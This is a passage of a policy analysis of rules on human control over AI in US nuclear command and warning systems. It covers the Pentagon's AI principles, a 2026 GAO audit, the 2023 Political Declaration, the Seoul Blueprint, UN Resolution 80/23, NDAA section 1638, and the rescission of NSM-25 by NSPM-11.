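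In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board recognised some of these difficulties. It wrote that most machine-learning models needed massive datasets, and that researchers had not settled how best to test newer models. It also saw a problem with models that keep learning after deployment, because someone would have to keep certifying that they hadn't picked up unwanted behaviour. Machine learning has advanced a great deal since then, but data on nuclear attacks is still lacking.

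The requirement for well-defined uses is easier to satisfy and could be valuable here. A team might show that its classifier is good at spotting rocket launches without showing that it can tell an attack from a test launch. If commanders treated the classifier's confidence score as the probability of an attack, they would be using it for something the team had never evaluated, and the principle gives the department a good reason to forbid that.

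But the principle sets no maximum false-alarm rate and no minimum amount of evidence for calling a system "reliable," so officials could approve the classifier based on simulations and a few years of trial operation. That may be the best evidence anyone can get, but it is much weaker than the word "reliable" suggests.

### Understanding it and switching it off

"Traceable" would require records of how the team built the classifier, including the sources of its training data, and staff who understand how it works. This would help investigators after a false alarm. It is less useful during one, when officers have minutes to assess an alert, unless the classifier can also show them which sensors and readings led to its result. The adopted wording supports requiring such a display if the duty officers count as "relevant personnel". It doesn't specify how much they need to understand, or whether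 the NORAD commander and the president also count.

Modern models make this principle hard to satisfy. The board noted that AI systems can make mistakes no person would make, such as when an image classifier mistook a turtle for a rifle, and that the cause may be unclear. Commercial secrecy adds to the difficulty. The Air Force told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

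The "governable" principle requires the department to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is fairly simple for a drone, but switching off a warning classifier during a suspected attack could leave the United States with less information at a critical time. The department would need a fallback, such as the older threshold software and enough officers who still know how to work without the classifier. An automatic shutdown could also be dangerous, because an enemy who learned what triggered it could disable the system just before an attack.

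Deactivating the system is also too late if the alarm has already reached the president. A better safeguard would let officers withdraw or downgrade an alert at every stage and notify everyone who had received it. The general instruction to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" could justify this feature, but a team could also claim to comply by installing only an off switch.

The other two principles add less. "Responsible" depends on "appropriate" judgment without specifying the level, much like Directive 3000.09. "Equitable" is mainly about unfair harm to people, though it might also require the team to check whether the classifier is worse at recognising missiles that are rare in its training data.

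### What the 2026 audit found

The board described the principles as guides to action, some of which might override others in a particular case. In 2021 the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed them in a memorandum that set out six broad "tenets" for applying them, on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO audit, described the tenets as a memo, "not a department instruction". She added that project staff understood the tenets to be important, but that they weren't rules.

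The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is in charge, writing the guidance and promoting AI across the department. Each service, agency and command has to apply the guidance to its own projects and find the staff to do it. For nuclear command, the Air Force, the Navy, the Space Force and STRATCOM would do most of this work.

GAO published its audit on October 14, 2026. In the summer of 2025, it surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and it later updated its project summaries to March 2026. It cautioned that the sample was too small to show how common its findings were. CDAO officials counted 378 AI projects in February 2026 but told GAO that the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). So the department didn't have a complete list of the projects its principles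 apply to.

The survey results were mixed. All ten respondents had taken at least one step towards governance of their project, and nine had set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body in their guidance. But four said that no requirements for their project matched the tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know. Six had identified risks in operational use, which isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the other four may not have looked hard enough for them.

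The department's central Responsible AI programme was in worse condition. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after the department adopted it. As of February 2026, the CDAO division responsible for the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The working council that coordinates Responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because its organisers had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The council also still had no charter. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write one and address the staff shortage, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither as of October 22.

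Most of the problems behind these results predate the department's push for speed in 2026. The council stopped meeting in the last months of the Biden administration, and the survey ended about five months before Hegseth issued the new AI strategy.

GAO and the press describe project types that include automatic target recognition, surveillance processing, tactical decision aids and AI agents, but none is a nuclear command system. STRATCOM wasn't among the ten organisations in the audit, which Bot Mutiny lists as the five armed services in the department, two intelligence agencies, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Several of these have nuclear responsibilities, but each answered for only one project. The audit therefore seems to offer no direct evidence about nuclear command. Compliance there could be better, because nuclear programmes have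 a stronger tradition of safety reviews, or worse, because they depend heavily on classified systems and a Marine Corps respondent told GAO that the Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment.

### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth gave the department a new AI strategy in a six-page memorandum on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum is addressed to all combatant commanders, including the head of STRATCOM. Its public text has no exception for nuclear forces, but it also has a classified annex. Hegseth gave every combatant command 30 days to name at least three AI projects to speed up, though STRATCOM didn't have to choose nuclear ones.

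Hegseth redefined Responsible AI in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He barred models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less objective, and told the department to use models free from vendors' usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

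Hegseth didn't mention or withdraw the five principles in his memorandum. GAO still described Responsible AI in October as the department's way of implementing them, so they appear to remain in force. But Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, so the memorandum probably prevails wherever they conflict. The memorandum also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from a statute. No statute backs the principles, so the board could presumably waive a testing requirement based on them alone.

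A company that sold the Pentagon a model under the "any lawful use" clause couldn't use its own terms of service to keep the model out of nuclear planning. It couldn't rely on the ethical principles either, because a use that violates department policy isn't necessarily unlawful. The remaining limits would be the law and the government's own restraint.

The strategy's list of blockers covers data sharing, security authorisations, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. The strategy mentions Responsible AI in a separate passage, although Defense One (2026) interpreted it as treating "responsible AI" and ethical considerations as "blockers" for the department to eliminate. This distinction is not very reassuring for a missile-warning classifier, since testing and certification are how anyone would establish that it was "reliable".

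The disagreement over vendors' limits soon led to a legal fight with Anthropic, whose Claude was the first commercial large language model authorised for classified networks. Freedberg (2026) reports in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that in February the company questioned the reported use of Claude to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran. The administration cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits. In May the department increased the number of advanced AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. In June President Trump issued NSPM-11, which ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict government use of their AI, with limited waivers. Anthropic was still contesting the label in October, when it asked the full federal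 appeals court in Washington to rehear its case.

### The argument over speed

The department wants to move fast because it sees military AI as a race. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, "Speed defines victory in the AI era." Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's model may be at a real disadvantage, so he wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. Frequent use should also expose faults that a long approval process would miss.

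The critics accept part of this. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the Pentagon removed barriers that were "long overdue for removal". But they object that its capacity to evaluate models hasn't grown to match the new pace. The department cleared seven more vendors without a comparable increase in staff, test facilities or legal support, and NSPM-11 calls for reliable and controllable AI but names no office to assure it and directs no money to the work. The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed testing defeats its own purpose, because operators won't trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly told Oliverio that responsible AI should mean the same thing as "operationally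 effective AI".

The department has the better argument for software that people can test every day and correct easily. An office assistant that makes a mistake can be improved within days, and its users will have learned something about its limits. Missile warning provides almost none of that feedback. A rare fault might not appear for decades, and the resulting alert might reach the president before anyone noticed the fault. The 30-day rule is aimed mainly at commercial models, and the Pentagon may never apply it to a launch detector. If it did, each update would replace a model that had only a month of operational experience, while confirming even the false-alarm rate in the example would take about 82 years.

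Caution also carries a risk in nuclear warning, because adversaries build new missiles and software that recognises only the old ones could miss an attack. A sensible compromise would be to run a new classifier alongside the existing system for several years, without letting it alert anyone, and compare their results. The five principles support this approach but don't require it.

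## Why does the 2023 Political Declaration no longer mention nuclear weapons?

The United States removed the sentence on nuclear weapons from the Political Declaration in 2023, while negotiating the text with other governments, and has never published a full explanation. The closest thing to an official reason is that the subject needed "much more discussion". One analyst says more specifically that many of the signing governments didn't want to seem to accept nuclear weapons, but he names no source. The remaining measures are worded generally enough to cover AI in nuclear command, but none of them requires a person to take part in a nuclear decision.

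### The two versions compared

The State Department published the first version of the declaration on February 16, 2023, in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces its twelve points. Under the second, states should "maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. This meant that people had to take part, but software could help them. Some early coverage overstated the point, including DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, which described it as a call to keep AI from having "any involvement" in nuclear employment.

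The final version of November 2023 has ten measures, lettered A to J. The table matches them with the points in the February version, using the copy of the final text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, 2023).

| February 2023 point | November 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal reviews and other steps to keep military AI within international law | B | New request to consider using AI to protect civilians |
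| 2. Human control over nuclear employment | None | Deleted |
| 3. Senior officials oversee all high-consequence AI | C | "All" deleted; "effectively and appropriately" added |
| 4. Adopt, publish and implement principles for military AI | A | States adopt the Declaration's own principles; publicity moves to a separate list of commitments |
| 5. Appropriate care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | E | The phrase on human judgment deleted |
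| 6. "Deliberate" steps against unintended bias | D | "Deliberate" becomes "proactive" |
| 7. Auditable methods, data and documents | F | They must also be transparent to defence staff |
| 8. Training for people who use AI or approve its use | G | New reference to automation bias |
| 9. Explicit, well-defined uses | H | None |
| 10. Rigorous testing throughout a system's life | I | Minor rewording |
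| 11. Ability to detect unintended consequences and deactivate a system | J | Both abilities become examples of "appropriate safeguards" |
| 12. Continued discussions, including about exports | List of commitments | Exports deleted |

The drafters edited almost all of the February text, but they singled out the nuclear point, the only one of the twelve that they removed completely. Ten of the other points each have a direct successor, and the promise to keep talking moved to the closing list of commitments. *How the United States Can Set International Norms* (Kahn, 2024) describes the revision as a consolidation of twelve principles into ten, which wrongly suggests that the drafters merged some of them.

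Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, compares the two versions and considers the other changes either improvements or very minor. That seems too generous to the edit of point 5. The February text asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in developing, deploying and using military AI, which is close to the main requirement of Directive 3000.09. The November text asks only for "appropriate care". People who use AI must still have enough training to make "context-informed judgments", but that measure concerns their competence and doesn't reserve any decision for them. Even without point 2, the February wording of point 5 would have helped a government argue that the Declaration requires a human in nuclear decisions.

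Other edits help the Declaration address nuclear command. Measure G now mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without questioning it, which is an obvious danger for an officer with a few minutes to assess a missile alert. The definition of AI ended with "taking action" in February and with "generating recommendations" in November. The new wording leaves little doubt that the Declaration covers a program that drafts strike options for the president.

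### Would the remaining measures cover nuclear command?

All ten of the Declaration's measures apply to "military AI capabilities", and the final text has no exception for nuclear forces. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the Declaration. He and Chris Jenks, a senior law-of-war adviser to the Army, write in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that the drafters meant the term to include weapons, decision support for leaders at every level, and systems that collect and combine surveillance data. A classifier that looks for missile launches in satellite data plainly fits that description, although Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover it.

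Under Measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", whether or not it is part of a weapon. Few, if any, applications have higher consequences than nuclear warning. Steene and Jenks give the senior review in Directive 3000.09 as an example of what the measure calls for, but that review covers only autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon would need some other form of senior oversight for a launch detector. It may well have one, since expensive nuclear programmes get a lot of attention from senior officials. Measure C stops at deployment. Once officers start using the detector, the measures on care, training and legal compliance apply.

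Measure I requires "appropriate and rigorous" testing. Steene and Jenks interpret this to mean that a system needs stricter tests if its failure would do more harm, and they apply the same logic to the safeguards in measure J. On that reading, nuclear software should meet the highest standard of any military AI. But the Declaration specifies no acceptable error rates or minimum evidence, so, like the Pentagon's own principles, it doesn't settle how anyone could show that a launch detector is reliable.

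Even together, these measures do not require human control. A government could build a machine to launch a retaliatory strike by itself and still follow measures C, F, H, I and J on paper. Senior officials could oversee the project, engineers could define the machine's purpose and test it in simulations, auditors could inspect its data, and it could have an off switch.

Two parts of the declaration still pose problems for letting a machine decide on nuclear war by itself. In the introduction to both versions, the endorsers agree that military AI should operate "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Such a machine would be hard to reconcile with that, although the sentence is about accountability and doesn't specify which decisions people must make. Measure B asks states to use AI in line with international law, and the International Committee of the Red Cross considers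 it extremely doubtful that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons lawfully. Nuclear-armed governments don't accept that view. Even if they did, the objection would apply equally to a strike ordered by a president and one ordered by a machine.

The deleted point would have settled how the declaration applies to nuclear command systems. It would also have covered warning staff and launch crews, because it applied to "informing and executing" a decision as well as to making one.

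### The explanations for the removal

The U.S. State Department launched the final text on November 13, 2023, with a statement titled *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The statement lists the endorsers and praises the "ten concrete measures", but doesn't mention that the draft had included a point about nuclear weapons.

The best evidence of official thinking is in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It attributes the removal to American consultations with allies, which suggested that AI and nuclear weapons were an area requiring "much more discussion". The quotation comes from State Department material, and the paper also cites remarks made at the launch by Bonnie Jenkins, the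 under secretary of state for arms control. This is fairly good evidence that the nuclear language was dropped during consultations and that the department knew what it was giving up, but poor evidence of what anyone objected to, because diplomats can use "much more discussion" to describe almost any disagreement.

Steene would be well placed to explain the decision, but the commentary with Jenks discusses each of the ten surviving measures and not the missing one. It quotes a US fact sheet on the Declaration's goals, one of which was to set norms that apply "regardless of a system's functionality or scope of potential effects". Perhaps some drafters thought a point about one kind of weapon didn't belong in such a general text. That is only a guess, and the department had been willing to include the point in February.

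Depp gives the most specific explanation. He writes that the point about nuclear weapons was dropped because many signatories were reluctant to "legitimize, in their view, nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them". He presents this as fact but cites no document or official. He was a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and may have heard it from people involved, but a reader can't check.

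The explanation is plausible because Austria, Ireland, Malta and San Marino, which all belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, endorsed the final text at its launch. They could read a sentence about how governments should make "sovereign decisions" to use such weapons as an admission that those decisions are sometimes acceptable. The sentence also asks countries without nuclear weapons to promise something they cannot do.

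A strong version of this explanation, in which non-nuclear states in general found the deleted sentence unacceptable, can't be right. In September 2024, ten months after the Declaration's launch, the second REAIM summit in Seoul adopted a document containing almost exactly the same wording. More than 60 countries endorsed it, more than ever endorsed the Declaration, and most of them had no nuclear weapons. A smaller group may have objected strongly in 2023, or governments may have needed the extra months to become comfortable with the wording. Depp's account also differs slightly from SIPRI's, which refers to consultations with allies, and many US allies rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence.

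Britain and France are unlikely to have been the obstacle. Both had accepted the same wording in a 2022 joint paper with the United States, and both accepted it again in Seoul.

A related explanation is that Washington dropped the point to win more endorsements. Kahn quotes a State Department official who wanted "not just a NATO buy-in" but support from Asia and Latin America. The timing also fits. At the end of October 2023, more than eight months after the first version appeared, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, recorded that no endorsing state had been announced. On November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 31. But the State Department changed many other things in the text, and it may have been holding back names until it had enough, so the jump doesn't show that the nuclear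 point had kept governments away.

The idea that the United States moved the subject to talks among the nuclear powers has the weakest support. Kahn and Depp both wanted this, and Depp suggested using the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but both were advising Washington on what to do after the removal. In May 2024 a US official publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would control nuclear weapons. This shows that the administration still cared about the subject, but not that officials had this plan in mind six months earlier. In Kimball and Giacomo (2024), *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart described the five-power talks as a place to explain nuclear doctrines and avoid miscalculation, and discussed the Declaration as a separate effort.

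The administration most likely dropped the nuclear commitment because it wanted a long and varied list of endorsers, some governments were uncomfortable with the commitment, and Washington lost little by omitting it, having already made the same promise elsewhere. The first reason is well supported, and the second rests mainly on Depp and the reported consultations. The third is an inference, though Depp also thought the omission would not significantly affect US policy.

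### What the endorsers did not promise

The United States, Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states known to have endorsed the Declaration. Wang wrote in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* that China was "notably absent" at the launch. Neither Russia nor North Korea was on the list of endorsers, and Depp wrote in March 2024 that India, Pakistan and Israel hadn't signed either.

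The removal had limited practical effect, because even with the nuclear point, the Declaration would have secured a promise only from three nuclear powers that had already made it. Keeping it might have made the other six even less likely to join.

The dropped commitment to keep people involved would have applied to work done by some endorsers without nuclear weapons of their own. Canada runs NORAD jointly with the United States, and NORAD's warning assessments are part of "informing" a decision. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands are widely reported to host American nuclear bombs that their own aircraft could deliver, so their crews might help to "execute" one. All five countries endorsed the final text, which does not commit them to keeping people involved in those jobs.

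Removing the nuclear provision also meant that governments could not use the Declaration as a benchmark for human involvement in nuclear warning and launch. If dozens of governments had endorsed that provision, they could have asked a nuclear power how it kept people involved, and the United States would have opened itself to the same question. The final text commits endorsers to releasing "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but a government can do that without mentioning its nuclear forces.

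### Other international texts on human control

The wording the State Department tried to spread came from a working paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted in 2022 to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The three governments wrote that they *will* maintain human control and involvement in the actions that inform and execute a nuclear decision. In February 2023 the department changed this to say that all states *should* do so, which made it broader but weaker. Su and colleagues also point to a passage in the 2022 paper on procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. The passage doesn't mention AI, but it is relevant to software meant to speed up decisions. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review has similar wording on human control.

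The Seoul summit's "Blueprint for Action" repeated the 2022 wording. According to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), the agreement was not legally binding and China did not sign it. Pakistan did, so the wording gained the support of a nuclear-armed state that had not endorsed the Declaration. For most practical purposes, the Blueprint restored the wording that the Declaration had dropped, in a forum that the Netherlands and South Korea had started.

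President Biden and President Xi made their statement two months later, on November 16, 2024, at their meeting in Lima. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes it as an echo of the three-power paper, but it is narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, also notes this limit. Still, the statement included China, which had signed neither the Declaration nor the Blueprint, and Scharre and Depp call it "a valuable first step".

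The UN General Assembly went further on December 1, 2025, in Resolution 80/23, which is specifically about AI in nuclear command, control and communications. According to *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, the Assembly's main request is that states adopt and publish policies affirming that nuclear command systems with AI will stay under human control and oversight and won't be able to start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. The request covers warning software as well as the final decision, and outsiders could examine the published policies.

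The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, along with Russia, Israel and North Korea.

| Nuclear-armed state | Endorsed the Declaration? | Endorsed the Seoul Blueprint? | Voted against the UN resolution? | Example of a statement on human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, as its author | Yes | Yes | 2022 three-power paper |
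| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2022 three-power paper |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2022 three-power paper |
| China | Not at the launch | No | No | 2024 statement with Biden |
| Russia | Not at the launch | No | Yes | 2026 report to the NPT conference |
| India | Not by March 2024 | No | No | February 2026 speech |
| Pakistan | Not by March 2024 | Yes | No | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI |
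| Israel | Not by March 2024 | No | Yes | None by March 2024 |
| North Korea | Not at the launch | No | Yes | None known |

The United States, Britain and France promised human control in 2022 but voted against a resolution on it in 2025. The change of administration in Washington can't fully explain this apparent reversal, since Britain and France voted the same way. The Observer Research Foundation thinks the nuclear powers wanted to avoid future commitments that could constrain their strategy. That explanation fits the resolution's request for published policies, which goes beyond anything in the three-power paper. The vote also helps to make sense of Depp's account of 2023. Many non-nuclear states are willing to support limits on AI in nuclear command when the text treats those limits as a step towards disarmament, but they may be warier of wording that the nuclear powers have written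 themselves.

Kahn suggested in January 2024 that a separate commitment by the nuclear powers could be "an easy win", but it hasn't been. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements supporting human control from seven nuclear-armed states, including all five that the NPT recognises. Russia reported to the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces, and India's foreign secretary promised in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. But the association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

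The governments don't agree on the vocabulary. Russia opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't define them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also found little clarity about national positions or about what "human-in-the-loop" and "human control" mean. Two governments could both promise human control even if one required an officer to check the raw sensor data and the other only required a president to approve what appeared on a screen.

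### The Declaration in 2025 and 2026

The Declaration grew quickly at first. It had 45 endorsers besides the United States at its launch and 54 in total when the State Department held the first plenary meeting on March 19 and 20, 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 161 participants from 60 countries attended. The endorsers planned three working groups, with the United States and Bahrain leading one on assurance (technical ways to establish that an AI system is reliable), Canada and Portugal leading one on accountability, and Austria chairing the third. Su and colleagues count 58 endorsers by late November 2024, and there is little public sign of growth since then.

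President Trump took office two months later. *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a rapid shift from Biden's emphasis on global leadership in military AI to a "more isolationist" position. The change was visible at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in early 2026. The United States sent a much smaller delegation than it had sent to Seoul, and neither it nor China endorsed the final document, "Pathways to Action". *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the document. An expert commission advising the summits had recommended in September 2025 that governments never allow AI to authorise a nuclear strike.

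In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn describe the Declaration's programme of helping other countries build expertise as work "previously done", and suggest that the REAIM summits take over some of it. Horowitz was a Pentagon official when the department launched the Declaration, so the past tense is probably a sign that the work has stopped.

The administration doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn its endorsement, but it has rejected part of the thinking behind the text. Steene and Jenks trace measure D, on unintended bias, to the Pentagon's "equitable" principle. Secretary Hegseth announced, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His new definition of responsible AI requires systems to be objectively truthful, secure and lawful. That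 overlaps with the Declaration's measures on legal compliance and security, but it has no equivalent of the senior oversight in measure C, the measure that would matter most for a new nuclear warning system.

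## Where is the rule of human control over nuclear weapons written down now?

Since June 2026, no public AI policy that binds the Pentagon has expressly required a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The Biden White House issued such a rule in October 2024, but President Trump almost certainly rescinded it with NSPM-11. The remaining texts are weaker: a promise in a 2022 strategy document, a defence act's statement of policy, which covers only how people carry out the president's orders, and a report that the Trump administration prepared for an international conference in the spring of 2026. A Senate committee has approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but the ban is still a draft and would not cover missile warning.

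### The 2022 promise

An early version of the rule was narrower than the one the Pentagon adopted, because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the work leading up to it. In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to study the technology, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association.

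The Pentagon went further in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), promising to keep a human in the loop, "in all cases", for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear employment. The promise comes at the end of a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches, where the Pentagon also says that its land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, that redundant sensors would detect an attack with high confidence, and that its forces could absorb a first strike, so the president would not have to launch while enemy missiles were still in the air. That context is a good reason to take "informing" seriously, because a mistaken launch could easily begin with a false warning.

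The 2022 wording doesn't mention AI, which makes it broader than most later versions. It applies to any machine, so nobody has to settle whether old threshold-based warning software counts as AI. The wording also covers orders to stop, so people would have to take part if a president called bombers back or canceled a second wave of strikes.

But the Pentagon did not explain which actions are "critical" or what a person must do to be "in the loop". The Arms Control Association uses a definition that it traces to the department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, under which a human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them. This definition works reasonably well for a strike plan but doesn't help in a warning centre, where nobody is selecting targets. An officer there who checks the raw sensor data before passing on an alert is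 clearly in the loop, but it is unclear whether the phrase also covers an officer who only clicks "forward".

Like other strategy documents, the review also had little legal weight, and the Pentagon named no office to check whether new software complied.

### Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act

Congress put part of the rule into law in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text. Congress declared it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It named three things to protect: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the "principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons.

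All three belong mainly to the last part of the launch sequence. Crews validate a launch message by comparing its codes with the codes in their safe, and turning the keys is a positive human action. An AI program that replaced the crews would conflict with the policy, and so would one that made forged orders easier to pass off as real. Section 1638 protects human action only in executing a decision, so that protection does not cover a classifier that detects missile launches, which helps to inform a decision.

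Congress was rather hopeful about AI in the earlier steps. The section opens with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion with no legal effect, that AI is an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks and strategic communications. Congress added that AI could make planning more efficient and so reduce the risk of collateral damage. The only caution that might apply to warning software is a general statement that "particular care" is needed to avoid making critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

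A statement of policy carries more weight than a sense of Congress. It is part of an enacted law, so a president can't cancel it by memorandum. Officials can cite it when they write more detailed rules, and a court might use it to interpret an unclear provision elsewhere. By itself, though, it normally creates no duty and no right to sue. When Congress wants to compel the Pentagon, it writes that the secretary "shall" do something or that the department may not spend money on something. The same act, for example, orders the secretary to report on autonomous weapons every year. Section 1638 contains no such order and uses the word "should" instead.

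Supporters have described the section as stronger than it is. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop it, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures that "final authorization" stays "firmly under human control". The section doesn't mention authorisation. Its drafters assumed that the president decides, and they protected the human steps that follow. If a machine issued a launch order without the president, the clause on human action would not literally apply, because there would be no presidential decision to execute. Such a machine would probably still compromise the "integrity of nuclear safeguards" in the ordinary sense of that phrase. Encode's claim that the section is the first US law on AI in nuclear weapons systems is better supported.

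### The October 2024 prohibition

The strictest version of the rule came from the executive branch. On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on AI in national security. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), released with the memorandum, prohibited agencies from using AI for nine purposes. The last was to "remove a human 'in the loop'" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate or terminate" the use of nuclear weapons.

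The framework turned the posture review's promise into an instruction, in similar wording. It bound the secretary of defense and the heads of other departments that used AI in national security systems, including the Department of Energy, which is responsible for making nuclear warheads. It applied to existing AI as well as new projects. It also gave American agencies a nuclear rule that the State Department had removed from the Political Declaration a year earlier.

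Agencies could not get a waiver from the prohibition, as Liang (2024) reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The framework's waiver clause, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), applied only to a separate set of risk-management practices. An agency's chief AI officer could suspend one of those practices for up to a year at a time. The ban was not permanent, since a committee of deputies at the National Security Council could update the framework and a president could cancel it.

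The ban also had a gap, because the framework prohibited only using AI "with the intent or purpose" of removing a human. Suppose a warning centre installed a program to merge satellite and radar data, and its officers came to trust it so much that they stopped checking the sensors. The officers would still be at their consoles and nobody would have intended to remove them, so the centre would probably not have broken the rule, even though little human judgment remained in checking the data.

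Other parts of the framework dealt with that danger by setting minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which included any AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. A launch detector would almost certainly have qualified. Before using one, the Pentagon would have had to assess in writing how it might fail and whether its data suited the task, and show in realistic tests that it worked. Where practicable, reviewers outside the development team would have had to evaluate it. The department would also have had to train officers not to over-rely on the detector, keep monitoring it, and list it in a yearly inventory for the president's national security adviser.

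These practices were more concrete than the department's five ethical principles. The framework deferred to Directive 3000.09 on AI inside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so the two together covered much more of the nuclear command network than the directive does alone. The framework also required US agencies to follow the measures in the Political Declaration, a non-binding international text, when they used AI for military purposes.

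The American Civil Liberties Union said the policy had "few substantive safeguards" and mostly let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce risks, Liang reported. That criticism applies to the high-impact practices, where the Pentagon would have assessed its own warning software and could have waived requirements it found unacceptable. It applies less to the nuclear prohibition, which gave agencies no such discretion, although they still had to decide what counted as "critical".

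### What NSPM-11 removed

The framework stayed in place for more than 16 months of the Trump administration. President Trump then wrote in section 3(f) of NSPM-11 that the memorandum "hereby rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House did not name the framework, list the associated guidance or mention the nuclear prohibition.

The phrase "associated guidance" almost certainly includes the framework. NSM-25 called for the framework, the White House released the two together, and the framework's introduction gives section 4.2 of NSM-25 as its basis. The nuclear prohibition was one line in the framework and had no separate legal basis there, so it almost certainly lapsed on June 5, 2026.

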